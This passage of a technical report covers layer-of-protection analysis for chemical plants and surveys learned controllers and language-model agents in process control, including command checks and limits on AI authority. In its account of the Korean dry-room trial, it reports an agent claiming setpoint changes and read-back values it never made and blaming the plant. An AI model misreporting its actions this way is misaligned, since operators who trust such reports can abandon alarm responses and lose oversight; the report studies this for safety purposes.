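The first term is the probability that both items have failed separately. It is slightly larger than the product of their average failure probabilities because hidden faults build up in both items over the same interval. The second term applies the single-item formula to the common failures.

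The scoring method in IEC 61508 gives β values of 0.5 to 5 per cent for logic solvers and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and valves. The analyst answers questions on topics such as separation, diversity, training and the environment, and the score determines β. For two transmitters that each have a failure probability of 0.005, the choice of β has a large effect on the probability that both fail.

| β | Probability that both have failed | Improvement over one transmitter |
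|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003 | 150 times |
| 1% | 0.00008 | 60 times |
| 5% | 0.00028 | 18 times |
| 10% | 0.00053 | 9 times |

At 5 per cent, common failures account for about nine-tenths of the total. Making each transmitter more reliable would still help, but adding a third identical one would help little.

The model also applies to the reactor's alarm and shutdown if they use separate but identical transmitters. At a β of 10 per cent, a common failure disables both with a probability of 0.0005. The chance that both layers fail rises from 0.002 to about 0.0024, and the vessel bursts 2.4 times in a million years. The designers can correct this by slightly lowering the shutdown's failure probability, from 0.02 to about 0.0155. They could not correct it this way when the layers shared one transmitter.

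Common causes of failure also limit how much protection whole systems can provide together. The guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards describes a safety system with a risk reduction factor of about 3,300 and warns against assuming that two of them would provide a factor of ten million. If one failure in 20 affected both, their combined factor could not exceed about 66,000. The guidance suggests pairing the system with a simple relay circuit, which has a factor of only 130 but shares little with the first system. In theory, this pair would provide a factor of 430,000, though the real figure will be somewhat lower.

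A β value allows for shared faults but can't be used to detect them. The questionnaire used to estimate β gives the same score whether or not an engineer has copied a wrong limit into both layers. For that fault the true β is 1, because every occurrence defeats both layers.

### Proof tests

The formula λT/2 assumes periodic tests for hidden faults, called proof tests. Kenexis explains that the standard requires a design that can be tested end to end or in segments. In an end-to-end test of the feed shutdown, a technician heats the sensor and watches the feed valve close. This covers everything between the sensor and the valve, whereas segment tests can miss a fault where two segments meet.

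A proof test finds a shared fault if the fault stops the equipment from meeting its specification, as when the same corrosion has seized two valves. It won't reveal an error in the specification itself, such as a shutdown limit set too high.

Tests can also create shared faults. A technician who calibrates all the reactor's transmitters in one afternoon with the same faulty thermometer introduces the same error into the control system, the alarm and the shutdown. Testing the alarm and the shutdown six months apart, with different people and instruments, makes this less likely. It also halves the average time a common fault stays hidden, provided that whoever finds it in one layer then checks the other.

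The second edition of IEC 61511 requires plants to monitor the quality and consistency of their proof tests, according to Derbyshire (2016) in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means*. The standard also requires them to limit how long a safety system may stay in bypass and to provide other protection in the meantime. As an example of how tests go wrong, Derbyshire says that a field technician who has to get through 25 pages of project history to find the relevant requirement will probably stop consulting the specification.

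### Independent functional safety assessment

The remaining method is to have somebody else judge the work. In a functional safety assessment, a team examines whether the safety system and the decisions behind it are adequate. At least one senior member must be independent of the project. According to guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards, an assessor checks that people followed the procedures, as an auditor would, and also judges whether the procedures and decisions were good enough. The plant must have an assessment before the hazardous material arrives, and Derbyshire reports that the second edition also required periodic assessments during operation.

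Of the methods described here, an assessment has the best chance of detecting a shared systematic fault that nobody suspected. Assessors are entitled to any information they need, including the original hazard study. They can ask where the reactor's temperature limits came from, find that every limit rests on one laboratory study, and have someone check that study. A proof test can't do this, and a fault tree would not include the laboratory study unless the analyst had already thought of it.

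The guidance calls assessment subjective and recommends checklists to reduce variation between assessors. An assessor with the same training as the designers may also accept the same wrong assumption. Primatech's *Common Cause Failure in SIL Determination*, a note from a process-safety consultancy, warns that even experienced analysts can miss common causes, and that shared locations and people are hard to eliminate even after they are identified.

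### Buncefield

On 11 December 2005, petrol from a pipeline overfilled Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in England. The tank had a level gauge for the operators to watch and a separate high-level switch that was supposed to sound an alarm and stop the flow from the pipeline (Brazier, 2025, *Buncefield failures aligned to the hierarchy of risk control*).

The gauge was known to stick. Errors during maintenance had left the switch inoperable. The official investigation found that its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and that the people who installed and operated the switch had not understood this. The alarm and the automatic trip both depended on that switch, so one fault disabled both, as a fault in the shared transmitter would in the reactor.

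The operators could not make up for these failures. After a confused shift handover, they did not know that Tank 912 was filling. The control system displayed tanks individually, without an overview, and they had other tanks on the screen. The depot had no effective leak detection, and they learned of the release when members of the public called to report a visible cloud. To stop the pipeline, they had to ask its operators, who had no view of the site.

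A fault tree drawn from the equipment diagrams would have shown the shared switch. But it would probably have treated the gauge and the switch as independent, since they were separate devices that failed in different ways. Both depended on the site's maintenance, which left an unreliable gauge in service and a critical switch inoperable. A β value could have accounted for some of this shared dependence, but only if the person scoring the questionnaire knew how poor the maintenance was.

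### What the UK regulator found in 2009

After the explosion, fuel companies sent LOPA studies of their tanks to the Health and Safety Executive, whose laboratory received 15 and examined seven in detail. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) reported the results in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, concluding that "many" of the studies failed to show independence between layers. They gave no overall count, but they noted at least one actual or possible dependency in each of the seven studies.

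| Dependency | Studies affected, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Tank gauge failure was a cause, and the gauge also served a credited layer | 3 |
| Two layers used the same programmable controller | 2 |
| The same operator had to act in two layers | 2 |
| Checks counted within a cause may have relied on the same gauge as a layer | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than seven because some studies had several problems. People were also a shared element in the wider sample, where both credited layers in 11 of the 15 studies were alarms that an operator had to answer.

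Some studies also multiplied too many steps within a single cause. One estimated that a ship would arrive with too much petrol and overfill a given tank once in 300 million years. It multiplied the number of deliveries by the chances that a third party, the paperwork and two operators would each fail to catch the excess. Chambers and colleagues pointed out that both operators' checks seemed to rely on the tank's gauge, which one of the credited layers also used.

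The reviewers accepted what the companies' documents said, so they may have misread some arrangements and missed others. The errors did not always lead to weak protection, since 11 of the 15 studies recommended a new or replacement system with a SIL rating. But those recommendations depended on the consultant's caution, because the calculation had understated the risk.

New guidance followed in December 2009, and regulators asked the 50 British sites with such tanks for studies based on it. Chambers and Pearson found that shared operators, valves and gauges still appeared in the new studies. In one study, a second operator checked the first operator's gauge reading by dipping the tank. The company gave each operator an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get a one-in-a-million chance that both would be wrong. The regulator's specialists consider 0.001 very low even for one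 operator, and two people who work together at the same site are likely to influence each other.

Chambers and Pearson recommend using THERP, a method for estimating human error that models dependence between people's errors. Under what THERP calls low dependence, if the first person errs, a second person whose error probability is normally N errs with probability (1 + 19N)/20. If N is 0.001 for both operators, this is about 0.05, so both would be wrong about once in 20,000 attempts.

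## What do learned controllers and AI agents do in plants today?

Learned controllers have run a few process units in Japan for several years. Published work on AI agents built on language models is mostly short trials and simulations. The table lists the main cases, classified by the four places described earlier: adviser, supervisor, direct controller and part of a safeguard.

| Plant | Status | Place of the AI | What it can change |
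|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation column, Yokkaichi, Japan | In use since 2022 | Direct controller | Two valves |
| Crude oil distillation unit, Kawasaki, Japan | In use since January 2024 | Direct controller | 13 valves |
| Gas-cleaning unit, Fadhili, Saudi Arabia | Running, with evaluation under way in October 2025 | Direct controller | The core process of the unit |
| Petrochemical control room, Ruwais, United Arab Emirates | Trial | Adviser, possibly more | Accounts differ |
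| Dry-room air plant, South Korea | Trial of 14 runs, 2026 | Supervisor | One setpoint per run |
| Mixing unit and stirred reactor | Simulation, 2026 | Direct controller (mixing unit), supervisor (reactor) | Pumps and valves; three setpoints |

None of the companies or researchers describes the AI as part of a safeguard.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The Yokkaichi column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with nearly the same boiling point. Two valves determine the liquid level in the column and how much waste heat it can use in place of steam. Weather changes disturb both. The plant's staff had tried and failed to automate these valves with ordinary control loops and with advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to set the loops' targets. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning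 in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa, operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

Yokogawa and JSR, which then owned the plant, gave this job to a learned controller. In April 2022, JSR sold its synthetic-rubber business, including the plant, to the oil company ENEOS, and the business became ENEOS Materials. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to work the valves there. The engineers then checked its choices against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and against live data. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted. After that, the controller moved the valves itself.

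From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI ran the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier", Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference in 2026. The existing alarms, interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) and other safety functions stayed in force. Fixed rules limited what the AI could do, and operators could switch it off.

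The column kept running under AI control after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system a year later. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the system had used 40 per cent less steam than manual control and had coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C over the year. According to Sakura, by 2026 it had been in use for more than four years without model-related problems.

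All these figures come from the vendor and its customer. The steam saving is relative to manual operation, so it is little evidence of what the AI would save on columns that a conventional controller can handle. ENEOS Materials chose this column because a conventional controller could not handle it, and Sakura advises against replacing conventional loops that already work well.

The 35-day test and the years of operation that followed may also be evidence about two different controllers. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later account that includes interviews with plant staff, says a new and more stable version took over in April 2022. The staff were also working on another model, which they hoped would hold the level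 within 2 per cent of its target instead of 5.

According to the interviews, operators phoned a manager several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later grew comfortable with it. An operator who can't tell an unusual but good move from a fault will find it harder to know when to step in. If the AI fails, the staff plan to stop it and go back to normal operation. On this column that presumably means adjusting the valves by hand, which the operators now have much less reason to practise.

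### Other learned controllers

ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks developed a separate system for ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery. The system has run a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks (2023). A year later, the companies put AI in charge of a much larger unit, which makes the first separation of crude oil. The AI monitors 24 key operating factors, uses data from up to 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves at once, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). It also keeps the unit stable while the refinery switches from one crude oil to another, a disturbance that operators need experience to handle. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both units as being in regular operation. The 2024 announcement does not describe any limits on the AI's commands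 or specify which safeguards stayed in force.

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several of its learned controllers were running together at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. They control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas by absorbing them in a liquid called an amine. The company calls the controllers "agents", but they were built with the same reinforcement-learning method as the Yokkaichi controller and are not language models. Engineers trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. Initial results showed 10 to 15 per cent lower use of amine and steam, about 5 per cent lower use of electricity and much less manual intervention. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time.

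The AI's role is less clear in a trial by the automation company Honeywell at Borouge's petrochemical site in Ruwais. Honeywell's product, Experion Cognition, predicts abnormal events 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would sound, so operators can intervene or let automated systems respond, according to Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward "autonomous control rooms" with Borouge Pilot* (2026). If the AI only warns operators, it is an adviser. But Honeywell's Jim Masso, quoted by Hydrocarbon Engineering, describes AI agents "actively managing process abnormalities", which would make it a supervisor or a direct controller. A safety analyst would need to know which role it has.

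Agents are also entering the software that engineers use away from the control room. Cassels (2026) reported in *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* that the automation company Emerson announced agent features for its chemical process software on 1 December 2026.

Companies choose which of these projects to announce, and they would probably not announce a controller that a plant switched off after a month. The published cases can therefore show that learned control is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

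### A language model on a dry-room air plant

Researchers at the Korea Institute of Energy Research have tested AI agents on a working plant and published their failures as well as their successes. The plant supplies a test chamber with very dry air, which some factories need for products that moisture would spoil. An ordinary industrial controller operates the plant's commercial equipment, which includes a chiller, heaters and a rotor that absorbs moisture. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, October 2026) reports 14 runs in which an agent could change one setpoint while the controller continued to operate the equipment.

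Every command went through a command check, a program with fixed rules. It checked that the command named the setpoint allowed for that run, that the new value was within its range, and that nobody had recently changed a setting by hand. It also limited the size of each step, the total change and the time between changes. If a command passed, the program wrote the value, read it back to confirm it and logged the result. The agent was given its goal, but had to learn from refusals which setpoint it could change and what the limits were.

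| | Humidity task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Bring the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C | Warm the chamber by 0.3 to 0.9 °C |
| Permitted setpoint | Humidity, 3 to 7 per cent | Supply-air temperature, 15 to 21 °C |
| Runs that reached the goal | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Time from first accepted command | 15 to 21 minutes | 57 to 65 minutes |

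In one humidity run, the agent raised the setpoint from 5 to 6 per cent, then lowered it to 5.5 when the dew point approached the top of the permitted band. An operator might well have done the same. In both unsuccessful temperature runs, the chamber was still warm from other researchers' daytime experiments, so the goal may have been unreachable, but the agent also behaved poorly. In one run it issued no command for about three hours. In the other it kept requesting changes after reaching the limit on total change, until five refusals in a row ended the run.

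The check refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the agent was not allowed to change in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one exceeded the limit on a single step. Eleven of the 15 were for the chilled-water setpoint. In these, the agent was following good advice from the plant's own documentation, which recommends adjusting that setpoint together with the supply-air temperature. The agent would probably have made fewer such requests if the researchers had told it the limits, so the refusal rate does not measure how often it issued dangerous commands.

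The agents' false reports are more worrying. In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes it had not made. During the three hours without a command, it reported five changes, and for four of them it also gave values it claimed to have read back from the plant. Twice it noticed that the setpoint had not moved and blamed the plant. With GLM-5.2, a large model that a plant can run on its own computers, 24 to 68 per cent of the agent's factual claims in a run had no basis in the data it had just received. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data at every turn, the share was 4 to 19 per cent.

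In the dry room, these false reports did no damage because the researchers relied on the command check's log rather than the agent's account. Around a reactor, they could disable a protection layer, the operator's response to alarms. If an agent falsely reported that it had opened the reserve cooling line, the operator might stop responding to the alarm.

### Fault recovery in simulation

When equipment breaks, a plant can shut down or try to keep running safely with what still works. Engineers call the second option fault-tolerant control. The Autonomous Industrial Systems Laboratory at Imperial College London, which receives funding from the automation company ABB, studies whether language models can choose the recovery action. *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2024) describes the lab's first test, in which models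 had to keep a desktop heater between 25 and 27 °C. The lab used this task, which an ordinary thermostat does well, to test whether checking and retrying would correct the models' mistakes. GPT-3.5 chose correctly 60 per cent of the time at first and 85 per cent after feedback on rejected answers, while GPT-4o was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

The laboratory now works with Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, under a rule that the language model proposes actions but never executes them. The reason given by Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, is that language models may invent the names of components, suggest impossible actions or ignore the limits of equipment. Recovery therefore goes through five steps:

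1. Monitoring software detects and names the fault.
2. The language model receives the fault, the state of the plant and an extract from a database of its equipment, operating modes and limits. It proposes an action in a fixed format.
3. A separate program checks the proposal, either against a list of permitted states or by simulating what would happen.
4. If the proposal passes, software applies it to the plant. If not, the reason for the rejection goes back to the model, which tries again.
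5. After a set number of failed attempts, a fallback designed by engineers takes over.

The ordinary control loops keep running throughout. No person has to approve the action, so a bad proposal that the check fails to recognise reaches the equipment.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (June 2026) tested the method on two simulated plants in *From Detection to Action*. The first was a unit that fills and empties four tanks, where the model chose which valves and pumps to switch on. The second was a stirred reactor with a cooling jacket, where the model adjusted the setpoints for temperature, level and feed flow. The researchers ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models.

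| Simulated fault | Successes with GPT-4.1-mini | Successes with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing unit: clogged line | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened outlet pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

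A single proposal took two to four seconds. A whole run, including simulation and retries, averaged 33 to 41 seconds for the mixing unit and 43 to 52 seconds for the reactor. That is fast enough when an operator would have 20 minutes to respond to a fault, but Vyas and colleagues rule out using the method for processes that need a response within milliseconds.

The weaker model made two kinds of mistake in the mixing unit. With a weakened pump, it correctly chose the route through the bypass pump but also switched on the weakened pump. With a faulty sensor, it chose the bypass even though the normal route still worked. It never left out a valve or pump that the plan required. Retrying often didn't help in these two cases because the model repeated the same error.

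The stuck cooling valve is the fault closest to the reactor example in this report. GPT-4.1-mini recovered every time, but typically needed about two retries before a proposal passed the check. GPT-4o-mini used all five retries in most of its failed runs, and the fallback then took over. A failure in the table therefore doesn't mean that the reactor burst, only that the language model did not find a solution.

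A fouled cooling surface removes heat poorly. In the run the researchers show in detail, the cooling valve opened fully and the temperature still rose past the normal safety threshold. The model then cut the feed, which lowered both the temperature and production. This was the right decision, but it came late. In a real plant with a feed shutdown set at that threshold, the safety instrumented system would probably have stopped the feed first.

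The tests were easier than a real plant. Vyas and colleagues assumed that the monitoring software had already identified the fault, which is often the hardest part. In the version of the reactor published with the tutorial, one simulation serves both as the plant and as the model that checks the proposals, so the check predicts the plant's behaviour perfectly. The mixing unit is also too simple to need a language model. Four of its five faults call for the bypass and the fifth for the normal route, so an engineer could list the responses in a five-row table. Vyas and colleagues advise against using their method where fixed rules already cover the problem. However, both models were small and already dated in June 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

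### Rare upsets

Protection layers exist for events that a plant may see once in ten years or less often. Published accounts of learned controllers describe more ordinary disturbances: changes in the weather, raw material or type of crude oil. Yokogawa's engineers examined how their controller would have acted during past problems at Yokkaichi, but the announcement gives no results. Yokogawa claims only that the controller can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

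A long period of normal operation is weak evidence about rare failures. If dangerous failures occur at a steady average rate, T years without one show only that the rate is below about 3/T per year, with 95 per cent confidence. Even if the Yokkaichi controller had no dangerous failure in four years, its true rate could be as high as 0.75 a year. The reactor example assumes a rate of 0.1 a year for its cooling control, which would take 30 years without a failure to demonstrate. Steam savings don't show whether the AI places more or fewer demands on the safeguards. The companies could provide better evidence by publishing how often alarms and shutdowns had to act before and after the AI took over.

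Ten simulated recoveries have the same weakness. A model that succeeds in all ten could still have a failure probability as high as 0.26. It would take 29 successes in a row to support the failure probability of 0.1 that the reactor example assumes for the alarm and operator response, and those successes would apply only to the simulated fault.

Joo and Kim come closest to testing unusual events on real data. Besides the live runs, they asked four language models to diagnose four real incidents at the dry-room plant from their records, such as a chain of equipment stops caused by low airflow. They also set five tasks that only involved interpreting readings. Across all nine tasks, the models avoided the most tempting wrong answer in 60 per cent of trials when they had only the names and units of the measurements, and in 80 per cent when they also had a detailed description of the plant. The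 improvement came mainly from tasks whose answers were in the description. For the two incidents whose lessons were missing from the description, the rate rose by 13 percentage points in one and fell by 3 in the other. The plant's operating journal contained those lessons, but the models searched it in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials.

Simulation can't fully close this gap. As Vyas and colleagues point out, their check can test an action only against faults that someone has already modelled. For a new kind of fault, it would simulate the plant incorrectly and might approve an action that makes things worse.

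## Can an AI controller be treated as an ordinary control system that sometimes fails?

Layer of protection analysis already allows for controllers that fail. The analyst has to know how often a cause occurs and whether each layer would still work, but not why the cause occurred. The reactor's feed shutdown responds to temperature, so it closes the feed valve whether the cause is a stuck cooling valve, a mistyped setpoint or a bad decision by a learned controller. A plant could therefore add the AI to its list of causes, estimate a frequency and strengthen the layers if the total was too high.

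Analysts already include human operator error as a cause, as Chambers did with the 0.25 wrong line-ups a year at the fuel tank. They do so even though nobody can inspect an operator's reasoning or list every mistake an operator might make, and the same person may respond differently to the same reading on different nights. Opaque reasoning and variable behaviour are therefore not enough to exclude AI from the method.

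### Authority and capability

*Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) makes the case by contrasting AI safety, which tries to make the model trustworthy, with process safety, which assumes that "every actor can eventually be wrong" and tries to keep the plant safe anyway. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues that risk comes from authority rather than capability. An AI that understands a reactor perfectly but can't change anything is not necessarily dangerous, while one that can move setpoints may be. Koelemij would let AI optimise, advise and coordinate if people can monitor and override it, but says it must not be able to alter shutdown logic or trip settings, or bypass a safeguard.

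In a layer of protection analysis, an AI controller's authority determines which scenarios it can start and how bad they can get, while its capability affects how often it starts them. A plant can verify authority by checking which valves and setpoints the AI can adjust, but it can measure the frequency of rare mistakes only by waiting for them. This is a practical reason to restrict authority first. For example, a mechanical stop keeps the cooling valve from closing fully whatever the AI commands.

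The argument also requires that the AI's failure not affect the other layers. If the AI could silence the alarm or work against the shutdown, the analyst could no longer multiply the layers' failure probabilities together.

### The floor under the failure rate

The usual frequency for a control failure, 0.1 a year, comes from clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511. Under the current wording, which Ed Marszal reads out on the Kenexis podcast, analysts may not assume that dangerous failures of the basic process control system start a scenario less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour. That is about 0.088 times a year, which most companies round to 0.1. The first edition, reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, set the same limit but exempted control systems built to the standard.

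Marszal gives two reasons for the limit. The first is that 10⁻⁵ an hour is the boundary of SIL 1 for functions that work continuously, so a company that claims a lower rate has to design, test and maintain the controller as a SIL 1 controller. The second is human error, since engineers often change ordinary control loops without a formal review, and an operator may leave a loop in manual. Marszal considers the figure very pessimistic for hardware alone, since it would imply ten dangerous failures a year in a small plant with 100 loops.

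The clause sets 0.1 failures a year as the lowest rate an analyst can assume for a controller that wasn't built to the standard, but a controller's actual rate may be higher. Engineers can use 0.1 for ordinary loops with some confidence because long experience suggests that the hardware fails less often than that. Learned controllers have no comparable record, so an analyst who enters 0.1 for one has mistaken the lowest permitted rate for an estimate. Even a learned controller that failed only once in 100 years would count as 0.1 a year unless the company built it to the standard.

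If the AI supervises a control loop by changing its setpoints, its mistakes add to the loop's own failures. If the AI and the loop each failed 0.1 times a year, the reactor would lose cooling 0.2 times a year and burst four times in a million years, twice the target.

### One demand a year

Suppose an AI agent controls the reactor's cooling and loses control of it once a year, from all causes combined. With the same layers as before, the vessel would burst 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00002 times a year, or 20 times in a million years, which is ten times the target.

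The plant can correct this by strengthening the shutdown. Its failure probability would have to fall from 0.02 to 0.002, which is SIL 2. Equipment with one dangerous fault per 100 years would then need a test about every five months instead of every four years, by the formula λT/2. This is inconvenient but feasible, which is the best practical argument for treating AI as a less reliable controller.

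One demand a year is also the upper limit of what the standard calls low-demand operation, for which analysts normally use layer of protection analysis. In the reactor, the operator who answers the alarm faces one demand a year. The operator fails to correct a tenth of these events, so the shutdown faces one demand every ten years on average. If the agent's mistakes heated the reactor too fast for the operator to respond, the shutdown would face one demand a year, which is the limit.

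Beyond the limit, multiplying demands by failure probability predicts too many accidents, as in Bridges and colleagues' example of a layer that faces ten demands a year. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, corrects this with a formula for a single-channel function with dangerous failure rate λ, test interval T and D demands a year:

H = λ(1 − exp(−DT/2))

where H is how often a demand finds the function broken. When demands are rare, this is close to D × λT/2. When they are frequent, H levels off at λ. The table applies the formula to the original shutdown, tested every four years, and includes the relief device.

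| Losses of cooling per year | Demands on the shutdown per year | Bursts per million years, by multiplication | Bursts per million years, by King's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 20 | 18 |
| 10 | 1 | 200 | 86 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 100 |

Random faults in the shutdown can cause at most 100 bursts per million years, however badly the agent behaves, but that is still 50 times the target. The limit applies only to faults that technicians repair once a demand has revealed them, not to systematic failures such as a shutdown temperature set too high.

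Frequent demands also lead to stricter hardware requirements. According to *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025), a SIL 2 function that faces more than one demand a year must keep working after any single hardware fault, which usually means a second sensor and a second valve. This requirement does not apply at one demand a year or fewer. If an AI raised the rate on a SIL 2 shutdown from one demand a year to two, the plant could therefore have to buy new equipment.

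High demand rates also occur without AI. King describes a vessel on an oil and gas project whose pressure protection faced about 22 demands a year, and found that between 1 and 10 per cent of the safety functions in five sets of studies had high demand rates. Engineers can analyse such functions once they know the demand rate.

### Evidence from failure-free running

If an AI causes dangerous failures at a steady rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T years is exp(−λT). This probability falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3, which gives the 3/T bound mentioned earlier. Supporting a claim of at most 0.1 dangerous failures a year takes 30 failure-free years at 95 per cent confidence and 46 at 99 per cent. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same rule in hours, with 300,000 failure-free hours needed to support a rate of 10⁻⁵ an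 hour at 95 per cent confidence.

The required 30 years can be counted in unit-years, so ten identical reactors running the same version of the AI could accumulate them in three years. A single dangerous failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 47 unit-years.

According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the rule holds only if the chance of failure stays constant, somebody detects every failure, the program's output depends only on its input, and future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. They describe a developer who assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

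Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, doubt that real programs meet such conditions. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. They also question whether running a million copies for an hour each can show what one copy will do over a longer period. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples violate the statistical model's conditions and so do not refute it.

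Ladkin's reply defends the mathematics, but a plant still has to show that its conditions hold. This is hard for a reactor, because the AI may respond worst to a problem that never occurred during the trial, such as a contaminated feed or a half-blocked cooling jacket. Hours of operation on one reactor also resemble each other, since they share weather, raw materials and staff. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, developed methods for cases where an assessor doubts that runs are independent. They found that in some of these cases a record without failures gives less confidence than a record with a few.

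A simulator can run 30 years of operation in much less time, but the result applies directly only to the simulated reactor. Assessors can also combine the operating record with other evidence, such as design reviews, by starting from a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it. Because they might choose a convenient prior, Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst prediction that any prior in a collection would allow.

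A plant doesn't have to claim 0.1 failures a year, though. Three failure-free years support a rate below one a year, which is tolerable with the SIL 2 shutdown. Since the analysis uses the rate of demands, the plant can count how often cooling is lost and the temperature reaches the alarm limit, instead of judging whether each of the AI's decisions was correct.

### Updates and drift

Daniels and Tudor point out that any change to the software restarts the count of failure-free years unless the company can justify keeping the earlier data. Suppose ten identical reactors run an agent that its supplier updates every three months. Each version then accumulates only 2.5 unit-years of operation, which even without a failure can't support a claimed failure rate below 1.2 a year.

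It seems wasteful to ignore the old version's record when the new one is supposed to be better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much of it an assessor can keep. Suppose the old version fails on a fraction p of demands, and the assessor is confident to degree c that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new version fails at the old rate with probability c and on every demand otherwise:

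expected failure probability ≤ cp + (1 − c)

If the old agent mishandled one cooling disturbance in 1,000 and the engineers are 95 per cent sure that the update is no worse, the bound is about 0.051, or one disturbance in 20. Nearly all of that comes from the 5 per cent doubt about the update. The bound is deliberately pessimistic. Testing the new version would lower it, but a good record for the old version can't make up for a poorly checked update.

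Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make software, so engineers can regain confidence only by running the changed program for a long time. Retraining a learned controller to correct one mistake carries the same risk, since it may alter responses that were previously good.

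Even if the model is frozen, the plant changes. Cooling surfaces foul, suppliers change and technicians replace instruments, so the AI gradually receives inputs unlike those in its trial. Koelemij therefore argues that one validation is not enough, and asks for continuous monitoring, periodic reassessment and formal control of changes to models and data sources. Marszal notes that ordinary control loops often escape such change control. A plant that managed its AI the same way would therefore be too lax. For an agent, change control should also cover its instructions, its tools and the documents it can search, because changing any of them can alter its behaviour even if the model stays the same.

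Demand rates also drift without AI. ProcessOnline's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a gas-fired heater whose owner cut the maintenance budget, so technicians serviced the fuel filters yearly instead of quarterly. The filters clogged more often, and the heater tripped five times in five years. The safety system had not changed, but the original calculation was based on quarterly servicing.

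The first edition of IEC 61511 already required plants to record the demand rates they assumed. Comparing these with the actual number of demands is a simple way to detect drift. If the reactor lost cooling 0.1 times a year on average, two losses in one year would occur by chance only about once in 200 years. A plant that saw two should suspect that the AI or its surroundings had changed.

### Moves the hazard study did not consider

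A wrong frequency estimate is easier to correct than a missing scenario. A hazard and operability study usually covers one deviation at a time, such as too little cooling or too much feed, but an AI that controls several valves can produce many deviations together. If each of the 13 valves on the Kawasaki crude oil unit could be too far open, too far closed or about right, there would be 26 single deviations but about 1.6 million combinations, not counting differences in order and timing.

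During the feed, an agent lowers the reactor's temperature setpoint to save energy. This slows the reaction, so unreacted liquid builds up in the vessel. When the agent later raises the setpoint to catch up on production, the accumulated liquid reacts all at once. Both setpoints are within the permitted range, and no equipment has failed.

The existing layers may not stop this runaway. The shutdown will detect the high temperature and close the feed valve, but the liquid is already in the vessel, so the analyst can't credit the shutdown in this scenario even though it works perfectly. If the alarm response and the relief device still work as before, the plant meets its target only if the agent makes this mistake no more than once in 500 years. Demonstrating that rate would take about 1,500 unit-years without a failure. The relief device may also be too small if the engineers sized it for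 a vessel with little unreacted liquid.

Speed can cause a similar problem. The alarm earns credit because the operator has about 20 minutes to respond. If an agent opened the feed wide and reduced the cooling within the same minute, the temperature might pass from the alarm limit to the shutdown limit before the operator understood the alarm. An agent that normally keeps the reactor just below the alarm limit may cause no extra alarms, but leaves less margin for the shutdown and relief device when something else fails. Koelemij warns of such gradual losses of margin, and of sequences of actions that are acceptable individually but unsafe together.

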